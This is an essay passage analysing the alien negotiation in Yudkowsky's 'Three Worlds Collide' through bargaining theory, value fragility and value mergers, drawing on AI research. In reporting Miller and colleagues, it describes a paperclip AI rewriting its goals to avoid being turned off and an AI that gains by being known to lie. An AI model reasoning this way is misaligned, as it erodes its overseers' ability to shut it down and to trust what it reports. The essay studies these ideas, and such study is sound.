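Humans could try this with the Superhappies. Leaving the Babyeaters aside, suppose humans think the narrow deal is fair, with 6 for each side, but the Superhappies insist on their offer, which gives them 8 and humans 4. If humans refuse, the Superhappies get 3. To keep the Superhappies' expected score below 6, humans would have to accept less than 60 per cent of the time. Humans would then face a more than 40 per cent chance of a war they would lose, and their expected score would be below 2.4. If the Superhappies got 5 from a refusal, humans would have to accept less than a third of the time.

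Yudkowsky's method only works if a refusal hurts the other side. He notes that a smaller deal does not punish a buyer of paperclips who can get the rest from the shop next door. The Superhappies have a similar alternative, because they can impose changes without human agreement. Yudkowsky's method also assumes that each player already has some idea of a fair division. He called this a "magical" ingredient, because utilities have no natural unit for dividing them evenly.

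People can disagree about that ingredient even if none of them is trying to favour themselves. With the invented scores and a fallback of 0, 0, 5, Nash's rule selects the offer, while adding the scores selects the narrow deal, which totals 17 against the offer's 15. Neither method favours any species.

Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when AI systems disagree in this way. In one of their games, adapted from an old puzzle, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. Bach has the higher total, 5 against 4, but Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. Multiplying the two players' payoffs gives 4.5 for the coin toss and 4 for either concert, so Nash's rule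 favours the coin toss.

The researchers trained agents on many rounds of this game, the prisoner's dilemma, and two versions of a game in which players collect coins on a grid. Some agents learned by anticipating how their moves would affect the other player's learning. Others used a form of tit-for-tat, cooperating according to a chosen standard of fairness and punishing players who broke it. The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately, as might happen if two companies built negotiating systems without consulting each other.

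Agents trained separately usually still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary coin game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. In the concert game and an unequal version of the coin game, separately trained agents that shared a standard of fairness did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different standards did much worse. In the unequal coin game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes punished the other player for following a different standard of fairness, as if it had cheated.

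Stastny and colleagues improved the results by giving agents several standards and letting them switch when they noticed a disagreement. In the concert game, agents then failed to coordinate only when they had no standard in common. But flexible agents were easier to exploit, because an agent willing to follow either of two standards will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Akon is in a similar position, since he can see the merit of the Superhappies' procedure while they show no sign of considering another.

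These were small games, and the agents knew exactly what each outcome was worth to the other player. Real negotiators have reasons to hide this information. Later work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group to which several of the researchers belonged, looks for ways to limit the damage from failed bargaining without requiring negotiators to agree first on what is fair. The group's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) warns that early AIs with human-level abilities might make incompatible demands in high-stakes negotiations, because intelligence doesn't guarantee skill at bargaining.

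DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives an example in which two AIs each commit a successor to demanding 60 per cent of some resource before learning that the other has done the same. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For instance, the two AIs could agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a war and abide by the result instead of fighting a real one. They would not have to agree on a fair split beforehand.

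A simulated war at the nova would save a great many lives, but humans would lose it. DiGiovanni counts it as an advantage that such schemes can leave each side's bargaining power unchanged. Neither side then raises its demands, which could make conflict more likely, or lowers them, which could make that side easier to exploit. The weaker party therefore avoids the destruction but still gets the unequal terms.

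Another of these schemes would suit the Superhappies, who can already redesign what they care about. An agent can give its successor a surrogate goal, a new concern that the successor values slightly more than the original one, so that anyone making threats will target the new concern instead. The Superhappies might make themselves care slightly more about some harmless monument than about human pain. A blackmailer would then threaten the monument, and nobody would suffer if the threat was carried out. The scheme would work only if the Superhappies conceded no more to protect the monument than they would have conceded before.

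### Did the Superhappies cooperate?

Akon finally accepts the offer, citing the prisoner's dilemma. He reasons that any species able to reach the stars must understand the dilemma, because a species that couldn't cooperate would have destroyed its own stars. He thinks the Superhappies have cooperated as fairly as they could, and that humanity can only do the same.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Yudkowsky argued in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) that the usual story about two criminals doesn't make people feel tempted to defect, because they sympathise with the other prisoner. He replaced that prisoner with an AI that cares only about paperclips, with billions of human lives at stake for the humans and a few paperclips for the AI. Most people then badly want to defect, and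 have to ask whether they should cooperate with something whose goals mean nothing to them. Akon is trying to answer the same question.

However, the payoffs at the nova don't fit a prisoner's dilemma. The obvious way for humans to defect is to blow up a star and cut the Superhappies off. After that, it makes little difference to humans whether the Superhappies meant to keep their side of the deal, so defecting is worth about the same either way. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting has to be worth more than mutual cooperation if the other side cooperates and less if the other side defects, and both can't be true if its value is about the same in each case. Humans should blow up the star if they prefer separation to the offer, and accept the offer if they don't.

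Several readers found flaws in the comparison. One pointed out that blowing up the star where the ships met would not bring the larger reward that makes defection tempting, because the Babyeater children would go on dying. Another noted that destroying Huygens would deprive humanity of the Superhappies' art, humour and technology. A third objected that the humans had earlier treated sparing the Babyeater ship as cooperation, and destroying it to "fix" the species as defection. By that standard, the reader argued, the Superhappies had defected and the crew was pretending otherwise.

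One commenter defended a looser use of the idea. The commenter argued that the prisoner's dilemma is only an illustration, and that the real principle is to consider, when choosing, how other people's predictions of your choice affect what they do. The commenter thought letting a confused Akon agree and then blowing up Huygens might be the closest equivalent to cooperation. This seems too generous to the humans. The Superhappies let the human ship leave after Akon had accepted, and they destroyed the ship whose crew had refused. If they had predicted that the humans would not honor his agreement, they might have destroyed his ship too. The plan in the True Ending depends on the Superhappies not predicting it.

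Akon's argument about species that reach the stars is also weaker than he thinks. A species that can destroy stars must have found some way to keep its own members from doing it, but that doesn't show how it will treat strangers. The Babyeaters knew the secret and included it in the archive they sent to the humans, without regarding it as dangerous. They also held their fire when they had the first chance to shoot. One reader concluded that humans should cooperate with the weaker aliens, who had cooperated, and defect against the stronger ones, who had not. But the Babyeaters' restraint may have rested on a misunderstanding. In their first message, they reasoned that since the humans had not attacked them, the humans must eat babies too.

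## Does the compromise destroy what each party cares about?

Even if all three species had accepted the offer freely, each would still have to ask how much of what it values now the final world would hold, and whether anyone would be left to value it. The answers can differ. A paperclip-making AI that dismantles itself so that a better machine can make twice as many paperclips has gained by its own standards, although it no longer exists. A father who takes a drug that ends his love for his children has lost something even if the children thrive.

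### Sums and products

Some goods are worth the sum of their parts. An AI that gets 80 per cent of the paperclips it hoped for has 80 per cent of what it wanted, whichever ones are missing. Other goods are worth little unless every part is there. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, compares human values to a phone number, since getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent like your friend.

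Suppose a species values five things. One compromise reduces all five to 80 per cent, and another keeps four intact and removes the fifth. The table gives the percentage of the original value that survives.

| How the five combine | All kept at 80 per cent | Four kept whole, one removed |
|---|---|---|
| They add up | 80 | 80 |
| They multiply | 33 | 0 |
| The whole is only as good as the weakest | 80 | 0 |

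The 33 comes from multiplying 0.8 by itself for all five ingredients. A species whose values are added together has no reason to prefer either compromise, but one whose values are multiplied should accept a modest cut in every ingredient rather than lose one entirely, even though that cut removes two thirds of the total value. The offer would eliminate human bodily pain, embarrassment and heartbreak, not just reduce them. How much it would destroy of what humans care about therefore depends largely on whether any of these is an ingredient of what they value or only a nuisance that comes with it.

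Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009), posted the day before the story began, that human value has several dimensions and that losing just one of certain dimensions would make the future worthless. His first example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. His second is the wish that feelings should be about something real. Without it, a mind could feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend while doing neither. His third is consciousness. A machine without it could make genuine discoveries, but nobody would enjoy them.

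His picture of a good future includes strange beings whose pleasures no human could understand, so he was not defending human bodies or customs. But he thought such a future would come about only if something still wanted it, and that once that desire was lost, nothing would restore it.

A LessWrong post, *On the fragility of values*, accepts half of this. It imagines a utility function with a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, whose total score equals its lowest component's score. If the programmers leave out autonomy, the AI provides none, and the true total is about zero. Adding a foreign goal does much less damage. If the new goal can never be worth more than one point, the AI will never give up more than one point of the original value to pursue it.

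This suggests that readers may be objecting to the wrong part of the offer. Adding a taste for eating infants might damage what humans care about less than removing pain would. But the added goal does little damage only because the AI drops it whenever it seriously conflicts with the AI's other goals, whereas the Superhappies expect humans to eat most of their infants, whatever else humans want.

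Carlsmith raises other doubts about fragility in another essay from the same series as his defence of tolerance. He cites the researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference, so they don't show that every small change is ruinous. The more general argument for fragility concerns extremes. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's observation that utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity, but would want very different things if they took their principles to the limit. Utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and believers might spend all their time singing praises in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

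Carlsmith replies that if this argument counts against aliens, it may also count against other humans. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in a machine that supplies only experiences. The argument could even count against a person's own later self, since reading a book or falling in love changes anyone's values a little. People who don't regard their neighbours' values as a catastrophe have some reason to doubt that small differences in values always lead to catastrophe.

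Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) gives an example in which the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others still scores 0.034. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's response, points out that with hundreds of factors the average future would be worth almost nothing compared with a near-best one.

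These figures describe futures that arise by luck, whereas negotiators can protect what they care about most. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines a dispute between people who want to end wild animals' suffering and deep ecologists who want to keep nature as it is. The first group could remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, and keep a few of every kind to preserve diversity. Each side might then be certain of getting 60 per cent of what it wanted, which is better than an even chance of getting everything.

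One of Forethought's examples lends some support to the Lady 3rd's position. A person whose life is going well except for chronic pain may have a life closer to the average than to the best. If freedom from pain is part of a good life, human lives have always lacked that part.

### Is the new hunt only an imitation?

The altered hunt would preserve what the Babyeaters value only if that does not include the victims' sentience. Their archive suggests that it does, because it clearly describes the children as sentient when their parents eat them and treats this as part of the holy sacrifice. Babyeaters also hold that every story is fundamentally about personal sacrifice and loss. A parent who ate a child with no inner life might resemble the mind in *Value is Fragile* that feels it has helped a friend when there is no friend. The Superhappies do not lie, so the parents would presumably know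 that the child had no inner life.

The Babyeaters might, however, keep most of what matters to them. Human parents love a newborn long before it can reflect on itself, and Babyeater parents might love their unaware young just as much. Each victim would also be a child who could have become a person, as the survivors of the hunt do, so giving up a loved child would still be a real loss to the parent. On this view, the change would remove only a horror that the Babyeaters had never needed.

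The archive's emphasis on sentience makes the first reading more likely. If that reading is right, the Babyeaters' compensation has the same fault as their hunt, because the infants eaten by humans and Superhappies would never have been aware of anything. A Babyeater who thinks the victim's awareness is essential would conclude that their species had lost the real practice and received only imitations of it in return.

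### Love and art without heartbreak

When Akon argues for accepting the offer, he admits that it would make humans "something less than human", though not much less. They would still have art, stories and love. He adds that he has gone entire hours without pain and that, on the whole, it wasn't a bad experience.

This argument works only if the value of a life is the sum of the value of its hours. A life might need some pain even if many of its hours don't, so an hour without pain may not show what a life without any would be like. Bodily pain is still the easiest of the three losses to accept. It warns people of injury, but a painless signal could do the same, and few patients think a dentist's anaesthetic has made their day less worthwhile.

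Love is harder to judge, but it would probably survive in a changed form. People who can't be hurt when a lover leaves may no longer mind much whether the lover stays, which sounds like a weaker kind of love. One reader proposed removing the capacity to fall out of love, but this would take a choice from the person who would have left. The Superhappies would also give humans a new form of closeness, untranslatable 2, which could make up for some of this.

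The effect on art depends on how broadly the Superhappies interpret their clause, which doesn't mention grief for the dead or guilt. Tragedy could survive without physical pain, but hardly among people who couldn't grieve. The Lady 3rd says elsewhere that her species has eliminated the causes of suffering, which suggests that she may have more in mind than the three items on her list. Even on the narrow reading, humans would lose part of the sense of humour that the Superhappies would be acquiring from them, because so much comedy depends on embarrassment.

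The final chapter, which follows the True Ending, contains the story's best case for pain. The ship's engineer has helped to destroy his home planet, Huygens, and has minutes to live. A crewmate suggests that he get himself stunned so he won't hurt. He refuses, saying that if hurting is so great a crime, "then the Superhappies are right". The pilot tells him it could be worse, since he could have felt nothing. For both men, pain is part of caring about fifteen billion deaths, and a person who felt none would have failed to take in what had happened. But their pain is grief and guilt, so the scene does little to show that a ten-year-old should have to feel the pain of a broken finger.

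### What do the Superhappies give up?

The Superhappies protect themselves better than the other parties do. Their two conditions, about total pleasure and lying, cover what they seem to regard as essential, and Akon asks for no equivalent on humanity's behalf. Having more babies may not be a burden to them, since one of them tells Akon that childbirth is the greatest pleasure they know. If they value the total amount of pleasure, their values are additive, and they would keep nearly all of them.

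The Superhappies would lose some of their present tastes, as the redesigned ships in the Normal Ending suggest. One reader of the True Ending would have preferred to blow up the star where the three ships met, partly because the reader thought the compromise would degrade the Superhappies' civilisation, which the reader considered more important than humanity's. The reader also argued that anyone who simply multiplies harms by the number of individuals affected should ignore every effect except those on the fastest-growing species.

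If there were a thousand Superhappies for every human, a loss of 1 per cent to each of them would add up to ten times the total value of humanity. This assumes that a Superhappy life and a human life are worth the same, which the parties' utility functions can't establish. But the example shows that a compromise might do most of its damage to the party that loses least per head.

### The Gandhi pill

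An agent might also object that accepting the offer would turn it into a different agent. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most AIs with goals would try to prevent changes to those goals. In his example, an arsonist alters a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. Before the change, the agent can foresee that its altered self would destroy what it now treasures, so it has a strong reason to resist.

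Yudkowsky makes the same point with Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want anyone killed. Telling him how much he would enjoy killing does not help, because he places no value on that enjoyment when he makes the choice.

The same reasoning sometimes favours taking the pill. Suppose Gandhi would kill one person after taking it, but somebody reliably promised to save a thousand others if he did take it. He should accept if he cares only about how many people die, but he may refuse, no matter how many lives it would save, if he also cares about never killing anyone himself. Omohundro also mentions a strategic exception, in which an agent might make itself want revenge even when revenge would harm it, and let others know this to deter attacks.

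People may also want to lose a value that conflicts with their other values. A commenter on *Value is Fragile* thought that most readers there would gladly give up the human habit of uniting around someone to hate. This change would still be an improvement by those readers' present standards, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

Goal preservation is therefore no reason to reject every merger, because an agent can accept changes to its values when the deal as a whole serves its present goals. A paperclip-making AI need consider nothing else, since it wants paperclips to exist and doesn't need to be there itself. Humans want there to be love in the world, but many also want to go on being the people who love, in roughly the way they do now. Akon, waiting for the Superhappies' ships, is afraid of becoming "something else that wasn't quite him", and a galaxy full of love would not make up for that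 loss.

There is also a practical reason to keep some people unaltered. Another critic of the idea that values are fragile, commenting on *On the fragility of values*, observed that humans get along with only a rough grasp of one another's values because they can complain and adjust. If the Superhappies have misjudged what love requires, an unaltered human could tell them. After a complete merger, no unaltered humans would be left to do so, and the altered ones might see nothing wrong.

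### Would it matter that everyone was happy afterwards?

The Normal Ending says that Akon lived happily ever after. Suppose all the altered humans said the same of themselves and thanked the Superhappies. If they were 99 per cent likely to approve of the change whether it was good or bad, their approval would not be evidence either way. The Lady 3rd makes a similar point when she rejects Akon's argument from her own shared pain. She tells him that evidence may be very likely if a theory is true without making the theory likely.

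Philosophers call wants that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, but hardly any of them described their health as poor or indifferent, while nearly half the widowers did. Forethought expects technology to make the problem worse, because people could engineer themselves and their children to be satisfied with tragically mediocre lives.

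The comparison with the widows is partly unfair to the Superhappies. A sick widow who says she is well is still sick, whereas the altered humans really would be free of pain, so their contentment would have a basis in fact. Their contentment with eating infants would have no similar basis, because the procedure would create both the practice and their approval of it.

Disapproval beforehand is also weak evidence. The Confessor's generation nearly staged a coup over what its descendants had legalised, yet he now tells Akon that those descendants are the world his generation "wanted to create". One reader of the True Ending attributed the human wish to stay human partly to status quo bias, noting that nobody is the same person at twenty-five as at five. But children grow up through experience and can usually explain later why their tastes changed. Elster distinguishes this kind of learning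 from mere adaptation.

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the altered people can give reasons that the unaltered would recognise. "My back no longer keeps me awake" is such a reason. An altered human who praised eating infants could give no comparable reason.

### The people who refused to change

Some humans in the Normal Ending choose death instead. A quarter of Akon's crew kill themselves, and he suspects that others waited only to be with their families. He thinks the proportion on Earth is probably larger, though the government will not publish figures. Many parents kill their children, despite official orders and threats to confiscate their property. The Superhappies would have tried to stop this if they had known.

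Akon shares the fear behind these deaths but cannot understand the choice. He thinks death is no escape from change, because it changes every part of a person into nothing. His argument is strong against anyone who objects to losing part of what they value. The lowest possible score in the table of five ingredients is 0, which is also the score for death. Death could be better only if the altered life had negative value, as Gandhi's might if he were certain to become a murderer. The infants that altered humans ate would never have been aware of anything, so it is hard to see what would make an altered human's life worse than no life.

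The parents had even less justification because, as Akon reflects, the children themselves would not have been so afraid of a world without pain. The children died because of what adults believed about suffering, which is close to what the Lady 3rd had accused humanity of.

He expects that once the survivors think more like Superhappies, they will regret these deaths far more strongly and will also regret that nobody ate the infants' bodies. Unaltered humans already share the first regret, but none share the second. The same procedure would deepen people's concern for children and give them a wish they would once have found revolting, so the survivors' judgement deserves neither automatic trust nor automatic dismissal.

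### How bad is an alien's idea of a good future?

Several of the story's first readers thought humans would lose little by accepting the offer. One said that giving up suffering, and coming to want to eat creatures that had never been conscious, "really doesn't seem all that bad" compared with the destruction in the True Ending. Another had no objection in principle to eating human meat if it was safe and nobody conscious had died for it, and was curious to try some grown from their own cells. A third would have taken the deal, and a fourth could not identify with the story's "fanatically masochist humans".

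Yudkowsky replied that the Superhappies are as nice as aliens can be while remaining "irrevocably opposed to human values". He added that they were so nice that some of his readers agreed with them, and he wondered how that would turn out in real life. His reply assumes that these readers are mistaken about their own values. The readers could object that they really do agree with the Superhappies, and Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless bliss, which suggests that such people exist.

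Forethought gives even readers who sympathize with the Superhappies a reason for caution. People who value pleasure and people who value getting what they want agree about much today, because good health serves both. As technology improves, the two ideals diverge, and a life designed purely for pleasure might end as unvarying bliss with hardly any wants. Someone who likes the Superhappies' first reforms could therefore dislike their eventual result. The offer would reduce this danger somewhat, since the Superhappies promise to start wanting more complex pleasures.

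In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky wrote that evolved aliens would very probably feel something like pleasure and pain, might well get bored as humans do, and would probably have no sense of humour. The Superhappies, who have to learn to joke, fit this forecast rather well.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Rob Bensinger discussed the wider question in a 2022 essay that recommends Yudkowsky's novella for its genuinely different alien minds. They guess that a universe shaped by a random alien species would usually be better than an empty one, and that cruel outcomes would be fairly rare. But they also guess, without much confidence, that such a future would be worth orders of magnitude less than one that ordinary humans made without superintelligent help. Their reason, which resembles the phone number example, is that human ideals are complicated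 even at their most generous, and another species is unlikely to share them.

Soares and Bensinger would welcome alien neighbours even if humanity got fewer stars as a result, because much of the value might come from two civilisations meeting. They imagine ant-like aliens who would gladly kill humans if they could, and who are about to wipe out a weaker species. They think humans should trade with the ants to save that species, but should not give up any of their own compassion as a concession to creatures that have none.

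By this standard, humans could offer the Babyeaters something in exchange for sparing their children, but could not agree to start valuing eating infants. Soares and Bensinger acknowledge that they rank futures by human values, which they think include a concern for other kinds of mind. A Superhappy who ranked futures by her own values could rank a human future far below a Superhappy one, and she would have the same reason to refuse any deal that made her care less about a human child in pain.

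## What happens when the merged civilisation meets more species?

The Lady 3rd's terms cover three species, but a universe where one nova attracts three civilisations probably contains many more. One of the chapter's first readers noticed how willing the Superhappies were to change their own utility function, and asked what would happen if they kept meeting aliens who all altered it in the same direction. Another reader, who didn't much mind the offer itself, warned that a general policy of compromise would dilute everyone's values "into oblivion".

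### Halving and counting

How fast values are diluted depends on how the merged civilisation sets the weights when it meets a new species. Suppose the Superhappies merge with one species after another. If the existing civilisation and the newcomer always get half the weight each, the Superhappies' share halves with every merger. If every original species counts equally instead, their share shrinks much more slowly.

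| Meetings so far | Superhappies' share, halving | Newest arrival's share, halving | Every species' share, counting equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1/2 | 1/11 |

Giving each new species half the weight would make the result depend on the order of the meetings. The Superhappies plan to deal with the Babyeaters first and humans afterwards, so under this rule humans would end up with half the weight and the other two species with a quarter each. If the order were reversed, the Babyeaters would get half. Every species would therefore gain by waiting until the others had merged.

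The result of halving also depends on how the species are grouped when they meet. If a civilisation of eight equal species meets a civilisation of two, halving leaves each of the eight with 1/16 of the weight and each of the two with 1/4. Counting gives each of the ten species 1/10, whatever the order or grouping of the mergers. The merged civilisation only has to remember how many species went into it. When it meets the tenth newcomer, for example, it keeps 10/11 of the weight.

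A small share isn't necessarily a loss, because the civilisation grows as it merges. Suppose each of eleven species brings one world, and a share of the weight is a share of the worlds. With equal counting, each species still has one world, plus anything the merger gains or saves. With halving, the Superhappies have about a hundredth of a world and the last arrival has five and a half. The warning about oblivion is therefore much stronger against halving than against equal counting.

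Counting does not answer the first reader's question, though. If all ten newcomers think some pain belongs in a good life, the Superhappies gain a say in ten more worlds but will be outweighed on most questions about pain in all eleven, including their own. They would do better if the newcomers also disagreed with one another, since opposing weights cancel. Even a small weight may be enough to get them what they want where nobody's preferences conflict, such as on how a ship looks.

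The Lady 3rd speaks of minimums rather than weights, but minimums can erode too. Her people will change only if their total pleasure does not "significantly decrease". Suppose they regard a loss of 2 per cent as insignificant and measure each loss from the current level. Ten compromises that each took 2 per cent would leave them with 82 per cent of their original pleasure, and fifty would leave 36 per cent. To prevent this, they would have to measure every loss from the original level.

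Later compromises could also undo some of the concessions in the first deal. The Babyeaters are supposed to give up eating sentient children in exchange for neighbours who eat infants. If a fourth species hates infant-eating and the civilisation compromises again, the Babyeaters lose part of what they were promised and still can't go back to eating sentient children. Any species that signs the first deal therefore has an interest in the terms of every later one, but neither Akon nor the Lady 3rd mentions those later terms.

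### What counts as one party?

Giving each party equal weight requires a rule for what counts as a party, and one reader found a way to exploit this. The crew could go home and blow up Earth's star, breaking humanity into isolated pockets. The reader expected the Superhappies to hunt down each pocket and force a fair compromise on it, and each compromise would make the whole civilisation more human. Humans have a third of the weight if humans, Babyeaters and Superhappies each count as one party, but ten twelfths if humans have split into ten pockets that each count separately.

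Counting individuals instead would favour the species that breeds fastest. A Babyeater parent may spawn a hundred children, and a Superhappy ship can split in two every 35 hours. Yudkowsky remarked in the comments that humans could also choose much faster population growth, using automated nannies. Weighting species by their resources would remove the reward for breeding but give them a reason to seize territory before the talks.

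The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, ran into the same difficulty while designing an AI that others could influence using few resources. The design is a fallback in case programmers can't work out how to give an AI human values. They would give it an extra goal that it cannot achieve alone but AIs elsewhere in the universe could satisfy using almost no resources. For example, the goal might be for every region the size of the observable universe to contain a "cookie", such as a particular small data file. Alien AIs would make the file in return for some influence over what the AI does, and some might use that influence to help the humans who built it. Bostrom calls such a goal porous because, like a sponge, it fills a large volume but leaves room for other things.

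In Bostrom's formula, the AI's score is roughly its score on its main goal multiplied by 1 + 0.1 × *s*, where *s* is the share of alien AIs that make a cookie. Suppose its main goal is paperclips and it controls 100 billion galaxies. Persuading another 1 per cent of alien AIs to make cookies raises its score by 0.1 per cent, so it would give up to 100 million galaxies for that. If the aliens capture 1 per cent of this gain, 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and those values control 1 per cent of their decisions, humans would still get about 100 galaxies. Bostrom's own figures are a billion galaxies given up and a thousand for humans, ten times what the formula gives. Someone with modest wants can do well with a tiny share of a very large total, which is another reason not to equate dilution with ruin.

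However, an alien AI could gain influence by making copies of itself, each with its own cookie. Bostrom warns that competitors might use as many resources on this as the influence was worth. He proposes counting only AIs that arose independently. A similar rule at the nova would treat the scattered human pockets as one party. But an AI would then gain by preventing others from arising, as would a merged civilisation that loses weight to every newcomer. Bostrom considers also excluding any AI whose existence the first AI could have affected, which slightly raises the chance that no AI qualifies.

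The Superhappies' main demand is hard to grant. They want every species to give up pain, and most of Akon's crew thinks humanity would lose a great deal by doing so. If the Superhappies wanted a short song from each world instead, they would find willing partners everywhere.

### Changing goals to get a better deal

If a civilisation is known for meeting others halfway, other species have a reason to exaggerate what they want. Suppose humans want to keep 40 per cent of their present pain, the Superhappies want them to keep none, and the two sides settle on the midpoint of 20 per cent. If humans claim to want 80 per cent, the midpoint is 40, which is what they actually wanted. The Superhappies do not lie, but a species that can edit its own mind can get the same result by sincerely adopting an extreme view before talks begin.

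Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, examine when an AI would change its own goals. It must expect the change to serve its old goals, care how others treat it, and have goals that others can at least partly observe. In one of their examples, two agents get nothing unless they agree how to split $100. An agent that has made itself find anything less than $80 terrible will probably get $80, because the other would rather have $20 than nothing. If both agents have changed themselves this way, they can't agree and neither gets anything.

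The same reasoning can make an AI kinder. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip-making AI whose programmers are likely to turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was strong enough. So it rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips and its programmers' desires, and later gives a third of the weight to humanity's flourishing. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if it were turned off. An AI much stronger than everyone around it has no such motive, so the Superhappies' willingness to change for weaker species is harder to explain as strategy.

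Honesty can also be a handicap. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the fields if they can't tell. An AI that cannot lie will announce when its castle is strong, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and it loses the castle half the time. An AI known to lie suffers only raids, because attackers learn nothing from what it says. The Superhappies could face the same problem as the honest AI if they met a stronger species.

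Repeated mergers can also turn an agent against its original goal. In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Suppose, using invented numbers, that war would leave the allies with 20 paperclips and 20 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave them with no paperclips and 60 thumbtacks. With half the weight on each product, war scores 20 and giving in scores 30, so they give in. The former paperclip AI has agreed to both changes and ends up working to rid the universe of paperclips.

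Miller and colleagues suggest that, as a safeguard, the AI should accept a new utility function only if the change scores better under every utility function it has had. The paperclip AI would then refuse the third AI's terms, because war scores 20 under its original function and giving in scores 0. The same safeguard would help the Babyeaters at the nova, since the merged civilisation could not drop its promises to them when a fourth species arrived.

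However, the safeguard makes it harder for the civilisation to make peace with each new species, because every merger adds another set of values that can rule out an agreement. It also prevents the civilisation from giving up an old value that it has come to regard as a mistake. If humans had bound themselves in this way centuries ago, people today would still be enforcing opinions they find absurd or cruel.

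Competition could produce convergence even without a policy of compromise. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs with the same technology, all short of resources, where falling slightly behind means death. An AI that gives a little more weight to being a reliable ally, and a little less to its original goal, attracts better partners. Its rivals must then go further, until almost nothing remains of their original goals. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to protect part of those goals, but each would be tempted to cheat. They would not necessarily become identical, either. If aggressive AIs do well among passive ones but badly among each other, both kinds can survive.

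### Could everyone merge without meeting?

In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander describes a single merger that every superintelligence joins, including those that can never meet. The argument begins with two players in separate rooms who have perfect simulations of each other's brains. Each can work out what deal the other would accept and whether the other would keep it, so they can cooperate without communicating. This is called acausal trade because neither player affects what happens in the other's room.

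Next, Alexander supposes that many universes exist and that a superintelligence eventually controls each one. The most powerful of them can calculate what the others probably want. A superintelligence that protects sentient beings might make paperclips out of an uninhabited star, while a paperclip maximiser in another universe spares a primitive civilisation in return. Arranging each swap separately would be inefficient, so they all replace their values with an average of everyone's. Alexander thinks joining this agreement always benefits a superintelligence, and concludes that every sane one would join.

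Alexander suggests that the weak may deserve as much weight as the strong, even though they have less to offer. He uses a puzzle in which God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, God asks you for $5. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicted that you would have paid the $5 on heads. Once you know the coin landed heads, paying only loses you money, but before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays. A strong superintelligence might likewise give weak ones full weight, because it would have wanted the same treatment if it had been weak. The merged agent would then maximise the total utility of all its members, which utilitarians would recognise as morality.

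Superhappies who reasoned like this would offer the same terms whether they were strong or weak, as Akon believes they did. But they would benefit from this generosity only when they met a stronger species that could predict it and reasoned the same way.

A page on Issawiki, also called *The Hour I First Believed*, finds a pact of this kind plausible but disputes many of the steps. An AI designed to consider only the effects its actions cause might never come to value acausal trade, however much it improved itself, so some universes would stay outside the pact. Two superintelligences might merge with each other and nobody else. Counting every individual rewards those that breed, while counting one superintelligence per universe leaves open how to treat those whose values gave them no chance of ever being strong. The page also expects the result to look alien to humans, partly because many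 civilisations may have botched the values of their AIs, and those values would count too.

Dai's paperclip and staple AIs, which both refused to merge, are another problem for the claim that merging always benefits those who join. A superintelligence that needs most of its universe to achieve anything gains nothing from a tiny share of every universe.

### Cooperating by thinking alike

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld reaches a similar conclusion without simulations. He starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike must each choose, without communicating, whether to give every other player $2 or take $5 for themselves. If all of them give, each gets $38, and if all take, each gets $5. Taking pays $5 more whatever the others do. But because the players think alike, your decision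 to give is evidence that the others will give too.

He adds that the universe is probably large enough to contain many distant beings who reason as we do but want different things, and that some of them care what happens far away. Someone who wants only to reduce suffering might live where little suffering remains, and could face a choice between a gain of 1 by their own standard and a gain of 100 by the standard of distant art lovers. One of those art lovers may face the reverse choice. If each helps the other's cause when doing so sacrifices little of their own, both gain, although neither will ever learn what the other did.

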